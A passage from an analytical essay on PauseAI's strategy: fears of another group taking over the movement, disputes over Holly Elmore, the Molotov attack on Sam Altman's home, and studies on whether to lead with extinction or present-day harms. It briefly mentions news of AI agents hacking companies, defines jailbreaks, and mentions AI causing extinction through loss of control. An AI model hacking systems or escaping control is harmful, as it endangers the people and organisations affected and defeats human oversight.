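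The government's response now affects the estimate most. Raising the chance of that response from 10% to 50% multiplies the estimate by five, while using Miller's higher chance of a catastrophe multiplies it by three. More than 70 parliamentarians were pressing Burnham in September to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). His November appeal on human control suggests that a British government may act on these fears long before a million people march. But the scenario requires talks on a pause, which he has not offered.

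The estimate also doesn't measure PauseAI UK's value. The commenter noted that a march that size might happen without the group, and that a British initiative might not influence the countries that matter most. The estimate leaves out any good that smaller protests do in the meantime.

### Could somebody else take over the movement?

One objection is that PauseAI is gathering a great deal of political will, but its leaders are not highly skilled politicians, and people who are will end up directing it. Tsvi, a LessWrong user, relayed this argument from a group chat whose members were often hostile to stopping AI research. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railroads but perhaps ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies might similarly set up a sham safety body, get it a seat on the panel that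 approves research, and then exempt themselves while blocking everyone else.

Tsvi did not think regulatory capture was likely or bad enough to outweigh the benefits of campaigning. Others replied that even a captured regulator might slow the race more than no regulator would. Tsvi answered that capture could also entrench the leading companies, which would make a real pause harder to get later.

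PauseAI Global takes the danger seriously. To guard against it, the group relies on a demand specific enough that supporters would notice tampering, a balance of power between the central organisation and its chapters, training that makes members wary of industry, and a refusal to take sides between political parties. A director of PauseAI Australia gave an example of how this can work. The director raised a volunteer's idea for ethical investment guidelines with other chapters, and within minutes a representative who had worked in climate advocacy warned that companies could abuse such guidelines, as they had with greenwashing.

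The safeguards have gaps, though. PauseAI depends on the organisations that draft treaty text to close the loopholes that a company would use. PauseAI Global can withdraw its name from a chapter that drifts, but it cannot stop the chapter's members from following somebody else. Gould estimates that about half of those who join in Australia care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI, and a skilled politician could appeal to them without mentioning a pause.

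Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, raises a related worry in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He expects a popular movement to drop extinction risk as it tries to please everyone, and to waste the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the law.

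Larger groups are already campaigning on AI. Irreplaceable called a US walkout for 20 October 2026, and its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partners, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. PauseAI US was not among them. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. That demand is close to PauseAI's own, and the organisers' page quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans, so the larger groups have not captured the issue. But PauseAI US is no longer the only group campaigning on it, and with so many progressive groups involved, a pause may become harder to present as nonpartisan.

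### Can PauseAI Global be judged apart from Holly Elmore?

The angriest complaints are about how Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, behaves. Dave Kasten, a safety insider, says she has repeatedly attacked him on Twitter for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and has likened him to a supporter of slavery. He also objects to her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic, and says Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known voices on extinction risk, publicly opposed them. Kasten treats this as more than a personal matter because Elmore has written that her tweets represent PauseAI US's worldview. Even so, he has told people that donating to the group makes sense if it fits their values.

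A PauseAI US staff member replied that the group's top priority is getting volunteers to meet congressional offices, and that Elmore is right to tell people that working for AI companies is wrong. Another commenter objected that this avoided the complaint, which was about personal attacks. One reader who went through Elmore's Twitter account, however, liked much of it and thought it was probably useful to have someone confront insiders about their ties to AI companies.

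Elmore describes her break with effective altruism as painful. She spent about a decade as an organiser in the movement, at Harvard and then at the research group Rethink Priorities, and says that she lost the job and a community that had been like an extended family because she pursued PauseAI. She thinks effective altruists want to stay on good terms with AI companies and demand rigour to avoid thinking about a pause. She complains that they stayed away from her protests and then dismissed a pause because the protests were small. She also alleges that Open Philanthropy, a major funder, serves Anthropic's interests and for that reason misled her about why it would not explore a pause, but her post gives no evidence of that motive.

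Her complaint about the protests is fair, but her manner has drawbacks. When one commenter told her her tone was driving away potential supporters, she accused him of threatening not to care about the problem. Someone else then pointed out that the first commenter had worked with a member of her team on the case for grassroots lobbying. Another commenter thought bluntness attracts people who have become disillusioned with effective altruism, which may also be true.

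PauseAI Global points out that PauseAI US has different leaders and a different approach. This distinction matters to donors, because money given to one group does not pay for the other's work, but it matters much less for reputation. One commenter said that whatever either group does reflects on both as long as they share a name. Kasten wants Global to be more open about how closely the two were linked in the beginning. When he and another commenter pressed the point, da Rui said Fournes would answer after his leave.

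### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 the shared name led reporters to ask Elmore about a man who had posted in an online forum that her organisation did not run. Prosecutors charged the 20-year-old with attempted murder after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 10 April, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had recently written that he feared AI would lead to human extinction, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited in Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026).

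PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's connection to the campaign. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. He held no role, attended no events and received no support. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

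Goldman quotes one of his posts, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum. According to Stop AI, he asked there whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. The reports show that he took part in a public forum, but not that PauseAI encouraged or knew of a plan. However, most of the details come from the two groups, which had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him.

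Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring their concerns can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

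PauseAI goes further and argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. Both arguments are plausible, but this case does not support PauseAI's, because the suspect had access to a peaceful campaign for two years and, if the charges are true, turned to violence anyway. Nobody can tell from one case how many other people the campaign steered away from violence, or how many its warnings frightened.

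## Should the campaign open with extinction or with present-day harms?

A campaign that wants a pause because of extinction risk can open conversations with harms that people already see, such as job losses, deepfakes or pollution from data centres, and raise extinction later. PauseAI's chapters have made different choices about this.

PauseAI Australia keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists, even though many of its recruits care more about something else. When somebody raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. A safety researcher who read about this approach was pleased, and said it was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in the UK.

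PauseAI UK says that it, too, focuses on human-level and superhuman AI rather than current harms. But it expects job automation or autonomous weapons to motivate many people more than extinction does, and calls these worries "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction. It places all these concerns on one spectrum that people move along as AI becomes more powerful. The 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" similarly starts with employment, and "not just" hints at something worse.

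Miller has argued that campaigners can build a broad coalition honestly by saying that they mostly care about extinction but would like to work with artists who have lost work to AI. He thinks most people are fine with that. Campaigners still have to decide which concern to put first in a speech or email.

### The case for opening with extinction

One member of PauseAI Global changed their mind about this after thinking about it for about a year. They had expected people who joined for any reason to become concerned about extinction eventually, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. But recruiting on other grounds was harder than they expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, and "literally zero" people took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got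 little attention.

The member now thinks PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does, including protests about something narrower. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments in 2025, protesters cited extinction as a major reason to care in their signs, speeches and a comic sketch. The member still called that protest a compromise, because the broken promises were easier to prove than the danger behind them.

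This experience is useful but a weak test, because links shared in large Facebook groups often get no response regardless of topic, and nobody shared an extinction message with the same group for comparison. Artists did come to the London march in February 2026. Transformer interviewed three picture-book authors and illustrators there, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything".

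The member's other reason was that success with artists would have pointed the campaign in the wrong direction. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (Mikhail Samin, 2023) makes a similar argument in more detail. In its scenario, campaigners persuade a government to worry about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, or about models that help people make biological weapons. The government regulates both, and AI companies spend billions solving them. The companies then continue to train more powerful systems within the law, until one kills everyone.

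The campaigners could try to amend the law before that happens. But they would have to get politicians to listen again, convince them of a different and much larger danger, and explain why they had not mentioned it before. Politicians might have accepted the original rules as a short delay to the economic benefits. They would now be asked to delay those benefits further for an unrelated reason, and the companies that had complied with the law would object.

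Samin also worried that some warnings make AI sound attractive. An intelligence agency told that a model could hack almost anything may want one. This seems a stronger argument against opening with hacking or weapons than against opening with job losses. Warnings about extinction through loss of control are less likely to have this effect, since no government wants a system that would kill its own population.

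Commenters objected that campaigners can ask for modest rules and also mention extinction. One compared the options using rough numbers. The commenter supposed an 80% chance that AI advances slowly enough for imperfect regulation to help, and a 50% chance that such regulation then works, which gives the imperfect rules a 40% chance of success (0.8 × 0.5). Holding out for rules aimed squarely at extinction was given a 5% chance of working, however fast AI advances.

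The commenter made these numbers up to illustrate the reasoning, and the answer depends almost entirely on the 50%. Samin claimed that rules written without extinction in mind would not prevent it, which would put that figure near zero. He later added a note that he had somewhat updated his views, and then a second note that the post still communicated something useful but did not fully represent them. His argument still deserves an answer, but it can no longer safely be cited as his position.

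The argument's weak point is its assumption that narrow laws stay narrow. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a counterexample. Much of the early pressure for the Act came after the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, whose father blamed harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed to her. The Act covered far more than such content, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

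That shows a law can be extended, but every extension still concerned harm to people who use a service or appear in its content. A pause would restrict which models a company may train, even if the company never released them. The founder accepts that nobody has yet shown that a narrow trigger can lead to rules on frontier AI, and says that claim is the one most worth testing.

### The case for opening with nearer harms

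The most direct evidence against opening with extinction comes from a randomised trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. Job loss scored 58 and harm to relationships 38.

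The index probably measures each harm relative to the others, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The index also doesn't show how many more people would act after reading about the environment, which could be 3 in 100 or 30 in 100.

The lab looked at behaviour as well as stated intentions. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned to measure whether people would join a campaigning group and whether they would take a tangible action such as signing a petition. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. But people can want AI regulated without wanting a pause, so the petition is only a rough guide to how many would support PauseAI.

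The proposal also planned eight groups of participants. If the trial kept to that, each group had about 430 people, and a difference in petition signing of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The difference between first and last place is more reliable than the order of the harms in the middle.

A later trial by the same lab gives another reason for caution. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five messages on about 3,500 British adults. Three made people more willing to act, but only one, which gave examples of protests that had worked, changed what they did. It raised clicks through to a real petition or a tool for contacting MPs by just two percentage points. PauseAI might therefore benefit from talking about its successes, whichever danger it mentions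 first.

Extinction also came last in a second message test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The researchers think extinction is hard to campaign on because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives.

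The two tests had similar results for extinction but differed on what should replace it. Jobs did best in one and only moderately well in the other, where the environment did best. This may be partly because they tested different harms, since Social Change Lab had no message about children and AI companions. A campaign that switched from extinction to jobs because of the first test might be choosing a message that is only moderately effective.

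Surveys by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, support the same conclusion. The foundation questioned more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that they worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job loss. Concern about losing control of AI had reportedly fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about it more. The foundation co-authored *From catastrophic to concrete*, so its surveys are not fully independent support for Trippenbach and colleagues. Worry is also a poor predictor of action. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but the environment did most to make people act.

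Events outside the surveys suggest that nearer harms can mobilise far more people. More than 800 American community groups are organising against data centres. The technology founder contrasts the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's February march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London, and a town can win a planning dispute by itself. But the overall difference in numbers is too large for these factors to explain.

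Some people will also refuse to join a campaign about extinction. One commenter on the founder's post thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong and that repeating them helps AI companies market themselves. The same person would join a movement against harms that are plainly visible now. Opening with jobs might bring this person to a march, but probably wouldn't persuade them to support a pause.

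Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common worry that extinction messages distract people from present-day harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms, though they remained more worried about the immediate harms.

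So PauseAI can probably talk about extinction without undermining groups that campaign on jobs or deepfakes. PauseAI UK's stepping-stone approach, however, depends on people who join because of their jobs later coming to care about extinction. The member of PauseAI Global who expected this recruited too few artists to find out whether it happens.

### Does the same answer hold for legislators?

The trials measured what members of the public do after reading a short text. A politician in a private briefing has half an hour, can question the person making the claim, and can do things a voter cannot, such as putting a question to a minister. Nearly half of the uncommitted politicians ControlAI met signed a statement that mentioned extinction, which would be surprising if the message worked as badly on them as it did in the trial. Even the technology founder, who wants campaigners to lead with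 nearer harms in public, thinks such briefings are critical.

Nate Soares (2025), who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that experts are too timid with officials. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

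Soares also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time Soares was writing, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. His account is better evidence that some officials will listen than that they will act.

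Soares and a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its failure. The friend thought the bill might have become law if it had been slightly weaker. Soares thought politicians had taken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because a bill that mainly required annual reports did not look like a response to a risk of extinction. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations.

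Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, gives another reason why a blunt warning might work. Politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about and did nothing to prevent. But nobody would be left to blame them for extinction, so this fear should make them more responsive to warnings about smaller disasters.

Using one message in public and another in private would also be a problem for PauseAI's strategy, which relies on voters to back up the expert's warning. If those voters have written to a politician about electricity bills, she can satisfy them by moving a data centre, and she has little public backing for signing a treaty. Opening with nearer harms may therefore produce a larger constituency that supports less of what PauseAI wants. None of these studies measured that trade-off, which matters more to the campaign than which message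 gets the most signatures on a general petition.

### What changed in September 2026?

Six months after extinction came last in the trial, large numbers of people joined a campaign about it. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, had put the chance of that within a decade above 10%. PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 15 or 16 September (Foot and IBTimes UK give different days). Foot reported tens of thousands of sign-ups without giving a source for the figure, though Miller also spoke of "huge numbers of people joining for the first time".

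PauseAI had been saying much the same thing since 2023, so its message can't explain the timing. Miller credited Coxon, saying that after Coxon's warning "suddenly the message clicks". Campaigners are expected to sound alarmed, but Coxon and Hubinger were unusual messengers. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company, and Hubinger gave the warning while still working at one. Louise Haigh, the de facto deputy prime minister, told a trade union conference that the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing the technology.

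Experiments offer only limited support for the idea that the messenger matters. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, worked on one about AI's energy use, which found very little difference between a message delivered by a scientist and one delivered by a journalist. But neither resembles an employee who resigns in protest, and energy use is much less contested than extinction. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes training trusted messengers for AI safety, as the British group Climate Outreach does for climate change. Training could help a vicar or a doctor explain the risk, but it could not give them what made Coxon credible.

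The news had also changed. The stories about AI agents hacking companies concerned present-day harms and also made losing control of AI easier to picture. Social Change Lab had already seen news affect its results when more participants wrote angrily about child safety in the week that the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. If the lab repeated its trial now, extinction might score well above 14.

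The warnings, the resignation and the hacking stories came so close together that the sign-ups can't show how much each mattered. Still, the surge suggests that extinction is not always a poor message for the public. PauseAI UK has long expected most of its recruits to join because of AI's progress, and its name to help newly worried people find it. A group known for talking about jobs might have been harder to find that week.

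However, signing up is easy, much like signing the petition in the trial. About 1,000 people marched in London two months later. Even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000 sign-ups, at most one person marched for every twenty who signed up, and some of the marchers had probably joined long before September.
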